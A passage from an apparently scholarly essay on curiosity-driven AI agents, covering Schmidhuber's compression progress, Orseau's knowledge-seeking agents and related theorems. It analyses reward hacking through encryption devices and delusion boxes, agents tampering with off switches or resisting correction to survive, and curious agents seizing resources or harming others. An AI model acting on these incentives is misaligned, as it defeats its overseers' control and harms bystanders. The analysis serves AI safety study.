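| Running time charged, stored prefix included | 2,010 | 1,011 | about 1,000 |

With the prefix included, searching takes as many bits as storing the sequence, and access to the seed again saves about n bits. Rayhawk's objection therefore still works when running time carries a logarithmic penalty.

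Yudkowsky's device would do much worse under this measure if it used a short key. In principle, a search program could describe the hour of noise with a prefix of about 256 bits, plus somewhat more than 256 bits for running time, so revealing the key would save only about 250 bits instead of 360 million. A device with longer seeds would avoid the problem. If each seed were half as long as the sequence it produced, the agent would gain about n bits for every 3n it observed, counting the time spent reading the seed. At Schmidhuber's data rate, that is 33,000 bits per second, still more than three times the most the landscape could yield.

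A real agent couldn't use the search program anyway, because in Schmidhuber's scheme the agent measures a compressor by running it on the history, and a search through $10^{77}$ keys would never finish. Looks similarly notes that the objection fails when running time doesn't count, but applies to agents with limited computing power, which Schmidhuber intended the principle for.

Unlimited computing power would cause a different problem. In the world with repeating observations, Viteri and colleagues give the agent two buttons. One reveals a hidden fact about the world as a 0 or a 1, and the other gives the result of a coin toss. Whichever button the agent presses first, it sees the same digit from then on. A compressor without information about which button is which receives the same kinds of history from both. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any such compressor, even a perfect one,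 the buttons can be wired so that an agent can earn the maximum reward by pressing the useless one. This shows that a short description of the past is different from knowledge of the world, even with unlimited computing power, though it doesn't mean that every agent with the maximum reward would press the useless button.

### Giving some data more weight

Looks observes that most people would find the compression gained from a revealed seed very uninteresting. This is weaker evidence against Schmidhuber's theory of human curiosity than it seems, because nobody can run a modern cipher in their head. A person who sees the key still can't compress the noise, so the theory also predicts boredom. The objection still applies to AI, because an AI could easily use the key.

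Looks proposes weighted compression progress, in which the designer gives no weight to progress on pseudorandom sequences and positive weight to progress on things like books and pictures of human faces. He thinks people work this way too, caring about faces and relationships from the start, and he traces even music and mathematics back to bodily experience. He concedes that the weighted principle is less elegant than the original.

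The weighting is also easy to get around. Suppose that faces have full weight, that a picture takes 100,000 bits, and that the agent already knows enough about faces to store a new one in 20,000. Looking at more faces then earns it almost nothing. But if a device encrypts the pictures first, each one takes 100,000 bits to store until the key appears and 20,000 afterwards, for a reward of 80,000. Encrypting the same face over and over would earn nearly the full 100,000 each time. Arbital calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a designer adds a penalty to rule out one bad option, the next best option is often very similar. To rule out all the similar options, the designer would have to specify which ways of learning are worthwhile. That is a judgement about human values, and compression progress was attractive because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

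Language models can now supply the weights. In a framework called OMNI, a language model trained on human writing judges which tasks are interesting, and such a model would probably dismiss an hour of encrypted zeros. Herrmann and Schmidhuber would rather base interest on the agent's own expected compression progress. They call a new object interesting in context when it allows a shorter description of what the agent already knows, or when what the agent already knows allows a shorter description of the object. A revealed key fits this definition because its 256 bits shorten the record of an entire hour. They also envision a system that alternates between learning from data and generating new data for itself. Like the agent with the device, this system would control its own supply of data.

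### Testing the agent on sealed data

Another remedy leaves the agent free to study whatever it likes but measures its progress on data that it can't choose. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, develop this idea. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it.) The designer sets aside a fixed test and keeps it sealed. If $\mathcal{E}(\theta_t)$ is the average prediction loss of the agent's model on the test at time $t$, the reward is

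$$r_t = \mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t).$$

The reward is signed, so the agent loses reward when its model gets worse. Over a lifetime, the rewards sum to $\mathcal{E}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_T)$, the true improvement from beginning to end. The sum has no terms for newly arriving data, because the test never grows. Learning the encrypted stream's key earns no reward, because the stream isn't on the test.

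A real test has a limited number of questions, so its score can differ from the loss that an unlimited test would show. If the difference is never more than $\Delta$ for any model the agent could reach, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, however long the agent runs. Mittal and Gupta checked the core of the proof by computer.

They also show what happens when a designer relaxes the conditions, using a model that learns puzzles on coloured grids:

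- **Scoring on the agent's own data.** The apparent progress was about 40 times the progress on the sealed test. Schmidhuber's formula scores the agent in this way, and the encryption device takes advantage of it.
- **Ignoring setbacks.** When a decline counted as zero, a model that kept forgetting and relearning collected 1.42 units of reward while its real performance fell slightly.
- **Training on the test.** With a test of only 24 examples, the apparent gain was 2.39 and the true change was a loss of 1.50.
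- **Releasing too many scores.** An attacker who saw only the scores, but could ask for 8,000 of them on a test of 200 examples, pushed the apparent gain above the permitted margin in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or drawing fresh samples prevented this.

The method improved exploration only slightly. The agent could practise on 24 kinds of learnable puzzle and 8 kinds of pure noise. An agent rewarded for progress on the sealed test spent 22% of its time on noise, compared with 50% for an agent rewarded for prediction error and 25% for random choice. Its final accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 37.6% for random choice. The experiment did not include an agent capable of building something like Yudkowsky's device, so the case against the device rests on the mathematics.

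The remedy also changes the kind of drive the agent has. The loss on a fixed test can fall only so far, so the agent will eventually have earned nearly all the reward available. Its goal is then close to a fixed external one, doing as well as possible on a particular test, and a capable agent would have a reason to break the seal. If the designer kept adding new questions, the arrival costs would return to the sum, and the agent would benefit from any influence that made new questions look hard and turn out to be easy. Mittal and Gupta assume that the agent can't alter the test. They also state that their guarantee doesn't show that the test covers everything its users care about, or that an agent that satisfies it is safe.

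### Why designers misjudge the best outcome

Arbital generalizes from the exchange to a problem it calls an unforeseen maximum. A designer thinks of several things an AI might do, sees that the best of them would score highly on some simple goal, and concludes that an AI with that goal would do it. But the AI can also choose actions the designer didn't think of, and one of those may score higher. An AI told to produce smiles might make people happy, or it might turn all available matter into microscopic smiling faces. Schmidhuber was right that science and art would earn reward, because they improve compression. But to predict that the AI would choose them, he needed to show that nothing else would earn more.

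The companion article *Missing the weird alternative* suggests why people make this mistake. They may look only for solutions they would like, just as someone with a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite. They may not search among strange options at all, or may stop once they find a pleasant option that helps. And if they are attached to a noble goal, they may take "this goal is not sufficient" to mean "this goal is bad". The article admits that the first explanation may prove too much, since it suggests that chess players couldn't search for the moves their opponents would most like to make. The article offers no experiments, and Schmidhuber's own case is mixed evidence for its explanations. His search for strange ways the drive could fail led him to analyse the dark room and the white noise, but he still missed a stream that changes from one into the other.

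The lesson concerns the best outcome for the agent, which a limited agent may never find. An encrypted stream earns no reward until the key appears, so an agent that follows its recent progress would soon give up on it, as the agent with four functions might have given up on XOR. Natural objects don't usually display random keys after a stretch of noise. But the device doesn't have to take an hour. With a new key every second, the agent would still earn 99.7% of the maximum, and a reward that arrives within a second is easy to learn from. Any agent with access to an ordinary computer would also have the necessary encryption software.

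Impatience would not protect the agent either. Looks also discusses how people discount future rewards hyperbolically, valuing a reward of $r$ after a delay of $t$ at roughly $r/(1+t)$. Someone offered 10 units in ten days or 15 units in twelve days will prefer the 15, but on the tenth day they will take the 10. Looks thinks this is why people enjoy works of art that reveal their structure at a controlled pace, since people left to themselves would take the quick rewards first and spoil the rest. An agent with this weakness would set the device to a short cycle.

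A mixture of drives could help, depending on how the designer combines them. In the example of the mining robot, a tonne of ore was worth 1,000 units and a saved bit was worth one. The device would earn that robot as much reward every second as 100 tonnes of ore, so it would stop mining. A cap on curiosity reward, like the caps in recent methods for language models, would keep it mining. But the robot could still use the device to reach the cap, and would then have no further incentive to explore the planet, which was the reason for making it curious.

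How dangerous the device would make a powerful agent depends largely on whether the agent can extend its senses. One cheap computer can produce 100,000 bits of noise per second, and the agent needs very little memory for the keys. If the agent could take in only that much, it would have much less use for extra matter than a paperclip maker. Like the 1990 agent with its flickering screen, it would still have a reason to protect the device and itself. If it could add sensors, doubling its input would double its reward, so it would have as much reason as the paperclip maker to keep expanding. It would not need science, art or people for its reward in either case.

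## Knowledge-seeking agents in theory: self-deception, survival and resources

Yudkowsky's device exploits an agent whose reward depends on how well a limited compressor stores its past. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau studied an ideal agent with the slightly different aim of finding out what kind of world it is in. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) places this agent "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of predicting without acting. AIXI also acts, but it needs someone to supply rewards. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't, because it acts to explore its world as well as possible.

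Nobody can build this agent, because it considers every computable world. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that a program could come close to the agent's choices by repeatedly revising its answer, but in general nobody could tell when it had made its last revision. The theory is still useful because it describes what a drive for knowledge favours when the agent's ability is no obstacle, which the experiments with robots and video games could not show.

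### Every computable world at once

The agent starts with a list of all the worlds that a computer program could simulate, including worlds with chance built into them. It gives each world $\nu$ a starting weight of

$$w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)},$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the world. A world with a 10-bit description therefore starts with eight times the weight of a world with a 13-bit description. The agent's overall prediction is a mixture of all their predictions:

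$$\xi(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu \, \nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}).$$

Here $a_{1:t}$ is the agent's first $t$ actions, $e_{1:t}$ is the observations that followed, and $\nu(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$ is the probability of those observations in world $\nu$. After each observation, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the worlds where that observation was more probable.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, gave the agent the same measure of learning as the 1995 agent, information gain, but with whole worlds as the hypotheses. If $h$ is the history so far, the expected gain from an action $a$ is

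$$G(a) = \sum_e \xi(e \mid h, a) \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h, a, e) \log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h, a, e)}{w(\nu \mid h)}.$$

The inner sum is the number of bits by which an observation $e$ would change the agent's beliefs, and the outer sum averages this over the observations the agent thinks possible. The agent plans ahead to maximise the total gain up to some horizon.

Orseau's 2011 agent used a simpler rule, seeking observations it considered unlikely. One version of this rule maximises entropy, the average of $-\log_2 \xi$ over the possible observations. Aslanides writes in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of such agents, that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking versions differ from AIXI only in the quantity they maximise.

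In a world without chance, the two rules agree. The agent is unsure of its next observation only because it doesn't know which world it is in, so it learns something from every surprise. The rules can disagree when some of the uncertainty is due to chance, as in this example with two levers. The left lever lights a lamp green 90% of the time in world A and 10% of the time in world B, and red otherwise. The right lever shows one of four colours at random in both worlds. The agent starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely, then pulls the left lever twice and sees green both times.

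| | Probability of world A | Entropy, left lever (bits) | Entropy, right lever (bits) | Expected information, left lever (bits) | Expected information, right lever (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.53 | 0 |
| After one green | 90% | 0.68 | 2.00 | 0.21 | 0 |
| After two greens | 98.8% | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0 |

An entropy-seeking agent would never pull the left lever, because it always expects two bits from the right one. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau conceded that his 2011 agent can become addicted to noise and stare at a detuned television forever. The information-seeking agent pulls the left lever until it is nearly certain which world it is in, and never has a reason to prefer the right one.

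### What the proofs establish

In all computable worlds without chance, both versions eventually explore as well as possible from wherever they are. The information-seeking agent also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. An ordinary Bayesian agent learns how much reward its own behaviour brings, but it can stay wrong forever about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Orseau and colleagues also prove that the information-seeking agent doesn't mistake noise for information and that it avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, which have no value to it because it would learn nothing more there. An agent that only sought to predict well might enter one, since a place where every action has the same result is easy to predict.

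The total reward can also have a limit. The expected information gain from an action equals the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and that entropy can't fall below zero. In the example with the levers it starts at one bit, so the agent can't expect to gain more than one bit in total, however often it pulls them. The same holds for an infinite list of worlds if the starting entropy is finite. The weights $2^{-K}$ don't quite meet this condition, because they spread too much probability over very complicated worlds, but weights that fall slightly faster do.

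A knowledge-seeking agent with finite starting entropy has a fixed amount to learn, so its reward must shrink on average, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. Schmidhuber's compression reward has no such limit, since the agent can earn more whenever new data arrive.

### The delusion box

Any capable agent will probably gain some control over its own senses. A robot that can tape a photograph over its camera already has such control. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau call any device that lets an agent alter its own observations a delusion box, and ask which agents would use it. At each step, the agent sends an action to the outside world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged.

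The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. How sure it has to be that the box exists depends on how well it would do otherwise. If $\bar{r}$ is the average reward it expects without the box, it will use the box once its probability that there is one exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2 - \bar{r}}.$$

An agent with an average reward of 0.5 needs to be about 67% sure, and one with an average of 0.9 about 91% sure. The agent can leave the rest of its observations unchanged and keep watching the world. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not solve the problem, because its proofs are about reward and the box does increase reward.

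The goal-seeking agent gets 1 unit if its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose it needs 20 steps to reach the goal in the world, but the box could show it a convincing sequence of observations in 3. Reaching the real goal is then worth about a millionth of a unit, and the fake is worth an eighth. The agent would try to use the box even if it thought the chance that the box existed was only 1 in 130,000.

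The prediction-seeking agent is rewarded for each correct forecast, so it would make the delusion box show something simple forever. In a world with a starting weight of $2^{-1000}$, it can expect to make roughly 1,000 mistakes before it predicts everything correctly. If all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, it becomes confident that it has one after only about 20 mistakes. It can then use the box to replace its observations of the real world with ones it always predicts correctly.

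With the same numbers, the knowledge-seeking agent can learn more with the box off. When the box is on, the agent can learn at most the 20 bits that tell it there is a box, because it wrote the program and already knows what the program will show. It can learn 1,000 bits from the world outside. The agent might try the box to find out how it works, but it has no reason to leave it on.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four that behaves as its designer intended. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, and the argument about the knowledge-seeker concerns a version that already knows the true world. Their knowledge-seeker also seeks entropy, so although it would resist the delusion box, it would not resist a television showing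 static, which is just as bad in practice.

Their goal-seeking agent is also a weak comparison, because its goal refers only to what it observes. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes scoring outcomes by the agent's model of the world instead. A paperclip maker of this kind would gain nothing from a picture of a million paperclips, because its model would represent the picture as fake. The proposal depends on an accurate model, but an error like mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer would be disastrous for any agent. A well-designed paperclip maker could therefore resist the delusion box too, so a curious agent's resistance to it is no reason to expect that agent to be safer.

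### Can an agent manufacture knowledge?

Orseau told Muehlhauser that, unlike reward, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He argued that the agent can't add new information to the environment, because it already knows what it would add. This argument resolves the delusion box case. It is harder to apply to Yudkowsky's encryption device, because the device picks a key at random and the agent doesn't know the key in advance.

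An ideal agent has no use for the encryption itself, because it has unlimited computing power and could find the key by search. Seeing the key at the end of the hour would teach it nothing. But Orseau's 2011 agent would still have a reason to build a random-number generator and watch it, since it treats every unpredictable digit as knowledge.

The 2013 agent can treat the device as another game of chance. Once it has learned how the device chooses keys, a new key earns it no reward, just like another colour from the right lever. The first few keys may bring some reward, because the agent can't yet rule out a world in which the whole list of keys was fixed from the start. But if its starting entropy is finite, the total reward it can expect from resolving such doubts is limited, so manufactured novelty is not a lasting trap for it.

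The argument here depends mostly on two assumptions, and a real agent may not satisfy either. The first is that the hypotheses describe whole worlds. If a factory makes coins, half of them fair and half landing heads 90% of the time, an agent with a separate hypothesis about each coin can learn up to one bit from each, so it can learn up to a million bits from a million new coins. The 2013 agent would learn how the factory works and then lose interest, because the type of each new coin is a matter of chance within a world it already understands. It would also lose interest in the details of any natural object once it had attributed them to chance. Practical curious agents usually learn about objects or situations separately, so they are more like the first agent, which would keep ordering coins.

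The other assumption is that the agent has unlimited computing power. Such an agent can work out all the consequences of what it knows, so a program it wrote itself cannot surprise it. A real agent can write a short program whose output it cannot foresee, run it, and learn to predict the results. If its reward counts this as learning, the agent can keep creating new things to learn, even inside a delusion box.

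### Reasons to stay intact

Ring and Orseau next make the agent vulnerable by putting its code into the world, where other things can read and change it. They compare the four agents with a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original code. Under somewhat artificial conditions, a reward-seeker with a delusion box has the same best strategy as the survival agent. The box supplies the reward, so the only remaining danger is that something changes the agent's code. The goal-seeker might look for a safe place to use its box, and Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to find one. The prediction-seeker is worst off because it has to look at the real world to stay safe, and it risks making mistakes whenever it looks.

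Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent can't be reduced to a survival agent, because it has no unlimited source of reward to guard and learns nothing just by staying intact. But it still has to prevent changes to its code so that it can keep choosing its actions intelligently. People who wanted to correct the agent would be part of the world that might change it, and its aim does not distinguish a correction from an accident.

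In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber had already built an interest in survival into his general formula. The agent maximises

$$u(t) = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T} r(\tau) \,\Big|\, h(\le t)\right],$$

the reward it expects between now and the end of its life at time $T$. He points out that this takes the agent's expected remaining lifespan into account, including the possibility of extending it "through appropriate actions". The game-playing agents had a milder version of this incentive, since death only sent them back to familiar scenes. For an agent that someone switches off for good, all later reward is lost.

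An agent's incentive to avoid shutdown depends on how much it has left to learn. Suppose an agent receives 100 units of reward today and faces a 1% chance of shutdown every day, which it could reduce to 0.1% by tampering with its off switch. The table gives its total expected reward, including today's, under two assumptions about how quickly it runs out of things to learn.

| Daily reward | 1% daily chance of shutdown | 0.1% daily chance of shutdown | Gain from tampering |
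|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Falls by 10% a day | 917 | 991 | 74 |

A paperclip maker with a steady supply of wire is in the position of the first row, and so is an agent rewarded for compression progress if it can always find or make new data. A knowledge-seeking agent must expect to move towards the second row eventually, which is a real difference in its favour. But 74 units is still more than nothing, so the agent in the second row would also tamper if tampering were easy and carried no penalty.

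### Room for more sensors and more computers

The theorems about knowledge-seekers assume a fixed set of actions and observations and ignore the cost of thinking. They can't show whether an agent would buy a telescope or a data centre. Csaky takes up this question in *Artificial Agency Program*, the 2026 proposal for an agent with a budget. The agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{k} \gamma^{k} \left(\text{progress}_k - \text{costs}_k\right),$$

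where $\text{progress}_k$ is its learning progress $k$ steps from now, $\text{costs}_k$ is a weighted sum of what it spends from its budget at that step, and $\gamma$ sets how much it values the future.

Csaky argues that curiosity creates pressure for what he calls capability expansion. Something always limits how fast an agent can learn, such as poor eyesight, weak hands, a short memory or slow computers, so the agent should spend its budget on whichever improvement adds most to its future learning. Suppose a new sensor costs 300 units and adds 2 units of learning progress a day from then on. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 per day, the extra learning is worth $2/(1 - 0.99) = 200$ units, and the agent doesn't buy the sensor. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, it is worth 2,000 units, and the agent does. So a patient agent will acquire more than an impatient one with the same curiosity.

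The only obvious limit on this pressure is the resources that improvements require. Csaky conjectures that in a finite world where improvements require few enough resources, the agent would keep making them until almost nothing limited what it could sense and do. He describes this as a limiting case and doesn't predict it for real systems. He also expects better learning and greater control over the world to usually go together, though with many exceptions. If he is right, a curious agent would often have a reason to take control of things just to learn more.

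The predictions are untested, but the argument is simple and hard to avoid, as long as improvements speed up learning. It is Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals, with learning as the final goal instead of making paperclips. The formula counts only what the agent itself uses, such as energy and computing. An agent that covered farmland with telescopes would therefore ignore the farmers' loss unless a designer had added it to the formula.

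### Why exploring everything is fatal

All this suggests that a curious agent would take good care of itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove something that seems to contradict it. Their agents seek external reward between 0 and 1 in a single life without restarts, and can't rule out any computable world beforehand. They call such an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such world $\nu$,

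$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\right] = 0$$

with probability 1. $V^\pi_\nu$ is the discounted future reward that the agent can expect from its own way of acting $\pi$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most that any way of acting could achieve from the same point. This is a modest demand. An agent that has fallen into a hole with no way out meets it, because nobody could do better from the bottom of the hole.

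The theorem also depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that in the true world the agent's prospects never come arbitrarily close to receiving maximal reward forever. Under these conditions, with probability 1, every event the agent could bring about either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means roughly that after some time the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity with a real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call losing this ability incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world nearly always has some way to come to harm, as a person does even with a pen.

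The proof depends on a lemma that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything again and again. It can't leave open a question such as whether it could fly if it jumped from high enough. Suppose it tries some course of action $n$ times and then gives it up for good. There is a computable world that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after attempt number $n + 1$. In that world the agent would keep passing up the best possible future, so it would not be optimal. Since it has to be optimal in every computable world, it can never stop trying any course of action.

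If each attempt at a course of action has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$. With a risk of one in a thousand, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand attempts and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time.

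Two of the existing designs with such guarantees, BayesExp and Inq, explore like the 2013 knowledge-seeking agent, in bursts that become rarer as less information remains. The bursts never stop, so they don't become rare enough to keep the agents safe. But the theorem doesn't directly apply to a pure knowledge-seeker, whose reward is its own information gain. Such an agent takes into account the learning it would lose by dying, so it avoids traps that it recognises, though it can still fall into others.

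An agent that wants knowledge only as a means can decide that it has explored enough. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions, one of which always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. For an agent that discounts the future by 10% per step, trying the uncertain action at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails has an expected value of 0.59, against 0.5 for always playing safe. If the agent tries the uncertain action at step 100 and it still pays nothing, the chance that it will ever pay is less than 1%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.46. A reward-maximiser such as AIXI would stop trying at that point and might miss something good. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable.

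The theorem doesn't specify how soon disaster comes, so it predicts little about an agent with a short life. It does imply that no agent can be guaranteed both to explore everything and to stay safe in a dangerous world. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn about the world or its mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. In a simple simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee's curiosity leads it to rely on people only while it has something to learn from them, and the arrangement is safe only if the mentor avoids disasters.

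A recklessly curious agent would probably destroy itself, but it could harm others first. The theorem covers every event, and the agent's destruction is only the example in the title. An agent with access to a deadly virus, for instance, will eventually release it unless the agent dies or loses access first. The more careful knowledge-seeker of 2013 would not have to try everything, but the proofs about it cover only its own learning. It ignores noise and avoids traps that would end its learning, and a virus that killed everyone else might not stop it from doing either.

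## Early risk writers on curiosity as a means or an end

Orseau defined his agents to seek knowledge for its own sake. In 2000, nine years before his exchange with Schmidhuber, Yudkowsky had argued that a well-designed AI does not need such a drive. He and other early writers on AI risk expected any capable AI to seek knowledge, but only as a means to its other goals.

### A subgoal of friendliness

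In September 2000, members of an email list discussed whether a superintelligent AI would be willing to serve people. One member, writing as Zero Powers, thought that only an AI with almost no curiosity would put up with such a life, and that nobody could build one because someone would have to force-feed it everything it knew. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would seek knowledge in order to grant human wishes better, and wouldn't need a surge of pleasure at the sight of each new solar system. Later that month, he argued that an AI needs curiosity to learn and discover, that it needs to learn and discover to become more effective, and that a more effective AI can be more efficiently "Friendly", his word for an AI that reliably benefits people. He concluded that curiosity is a reasonable subgoal and saw no need to give it "independent motive force".

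He made this a design rule the following year. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) calls an AI's terminal goals supergoals and its instrumental goals subgoals. His AI has a single supergoal, Friendliness. If the programmers want something only as a means, the AI should, without exception, want it only as a means too.

His example of what goes wrong otherwise is an AI whose supergoal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics. It turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. The programmers wanted the proof so that someone could read it, but they gave the AI the goal without the reason for it. Schmidhuber's way of building in curiosity also conflicts with the rule, since he wanted curiosity as a means but gave it to his agents as an end.

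An AI that wants to learn only as a means has to believe that learning works, and a new AI has no experience to base this on. Yudkowsky's answer is that the programmers can simply tell it, and he works through the statement "curiosity leads to discoveries" with Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI starts out thinking the statement only 10% likely. It also thinks that the programmers would make the statement 90% of the time if it were true, but only once in 10,000 cases if it were false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmers then make the statement in 9,000 where it is true and 9 where it is false. When the AI hears it, the probability rises to

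$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 9} \approx 99.9\%.$$

Yudkowsky admits that he made up the numbers. The AI is convinced mainly because it thinks its programmers are very unlikely to make a false statement, so the method works only on an AI that already trusts them and understands what they mean by curiosity. He expected the AI's idea of curiosity to be sketchy at first and to improve with experience. No AI of the time could have followed such an explanation, but Schmidhuber's reward worked in agents without any such understanding.

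*Creating Friendly AI* also lists subgoals that would arise from a wide range of supergoals without anyone designing them. Yudkowsky wanted designers "to work with" some of these, including curiosity, self-enhancement and a functional equivalent of the human sense of beauty, and to avoid others, such as turning human bodies into computing material. In 2001 he regarded curiosity as useful and more or less inevitable, provided that it stayed a subgoal.

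### What knowledge is worth to an agent that wants something else

Omohundro's chess robot would like money for chess books and tutors, so it treats knowledge as a means to better chess. Omohundro calls such tendencies "basic drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests a psychological pull. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, but few would say they have a drive to. Schmidhuber's built-in curiosity is closer to a drive in this psychological sense.

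Bostrom expects intelligent agents to value many kinds of information, but not all. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and knowledge can take more time or storage than it is worth. He mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He thinks an agent would strongly want to improve its mind in one special case, where it has nearly unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence and shaping the future as it likes. Even then, it would want a better mind as a means to its goals. Bostrom mentions curiosity itself only when he warns that an intelligent agent need not have it.

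The value of information, or how much an agent can expect to gain by learning something before it decides, makes this attitude precise. Take a machine with two levers. The left lever pays 5 coins on every pull. The right lever pays either 10 coins every time or nothing ever, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it is the good kind. If the agent has $N$ pulls left, it can expect $5N$ coins from the left lever alone. If it tries the right lever once and then stays with the better one, it can expect

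$$0.2 \times 10N + 0.8 \times 5(N-1) = 6N - 4.$$

| Pulls left | Left lever only | Try the right lever once | Gain from exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 596 | 96 |
| 10 | 50 | 56 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | −1 |

The information is worth $N$ coins, and the agent gives up 4 coins on average to get it. An agent that looked only one pull ahead would never try the right lever, because that lever pays only 2 coins on average. An agent that plans ahead tries it if at least five pulls remain. One pull shows which lever is better, so further information is then worth nothing, and the agent pulls the better lever until the end.

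So far, an agent rewarded for information gain would behave in much the same way, since it too has nothing more to learn after one pull. To see the difference, suppose there is a third lever that always pays the same amount, either 1, 2, 3 or 4 coins, and the agent thinks all four equally likely. Finding out which would give the agent 2 bits of information, but that information has no value because the left lever pays more in any case. An agent that wants only coins will never pull the third lever. If a designer adds a curiosity reward worth 2 coins per bit, the agent can expect 2.5 coins from the lever and the equivalent of 4 more from its curiosity. That total is more than the 5 coins from the left lever, so the agent gives up coins to satisfy its curiosity.

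The agent stops exploring for good only because the levers never change. Suppose it has found the right lever worthless, but there is now a 1% chance that someone has repaired it. With 1,000 pulls left, checking once costs about 5 coins on average and brings an expected gain of 50. An agent that cares only about coins therefore has a reason to keep checking in a changing world. It stops when fewer than about 100 pulls remain.

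### Boredom as a human peculiarity

In January 2009, Yudkowsky published two blog posts about what the same calculation implies for a future run by machines. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as human qualities so important that losing any one of them would destroy most of the value of the future. People don't get bored with breathing or thinking, but they do get bored with playing the same level of a video game forever, even if a few pixels change colour each time. Between these extremes, they want a steady supply of activities that teach them something new. Yudkowsky roughly defines the novel as something with a learnable element that earlier insights don't cover, which is close to Schmidhuber's definition of the interesting. But the human standard differs from compression progress when a device keeps encrypting zeros with new keys. By the human standard,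 this is as repetitive as the recoloured game level, while an agent rewarded for compression progress could enjoy it forever.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution made people curious because exploring helped their ancestors, but that people now want novelty for its own sake. He warns that although every rational agent has to explore, they will not necessarily all share this taste. An AI that valued only paperclips would at first put a lot of effort into finding better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As its research brought smaller improvements, it would do less research, until it did almost nothing but make paperclips by the best method it knew.

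*Value is Fragile* (2009), published later that month, imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom. The mind finds the single best experience and replays it forever. In the comments, Yudkowsky roughly estimated the odds that other minds would want a steady trickle of novelty, as people do. He rated them medium for evolved aliens and low for a paperclip maker that had improved itself or that careless programmers had built.

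Readers raised several objections to Yudkowsky's argument. One doubted that he was describing human boredom, since many people are content to keep winning in the same way for years, and want a new car for the status it brings. Another asked how a paperclip maker could be dull if it had to master spaceflight, nanotechnology and the dismantling of planets. This objection has some force because the research phase could last a very long time, but Yudkowsky's claim is about what comes after it. A third reader pointed out that an AI can settle into one routine only if it has no serious rivals. An agent that stops checking what its rivals are doing may lose to them, so it has a reason to keep checking, as it does with a lever that someone may have repaired. Competition would therefore keep the agent learning, but only about things that helped it compete.

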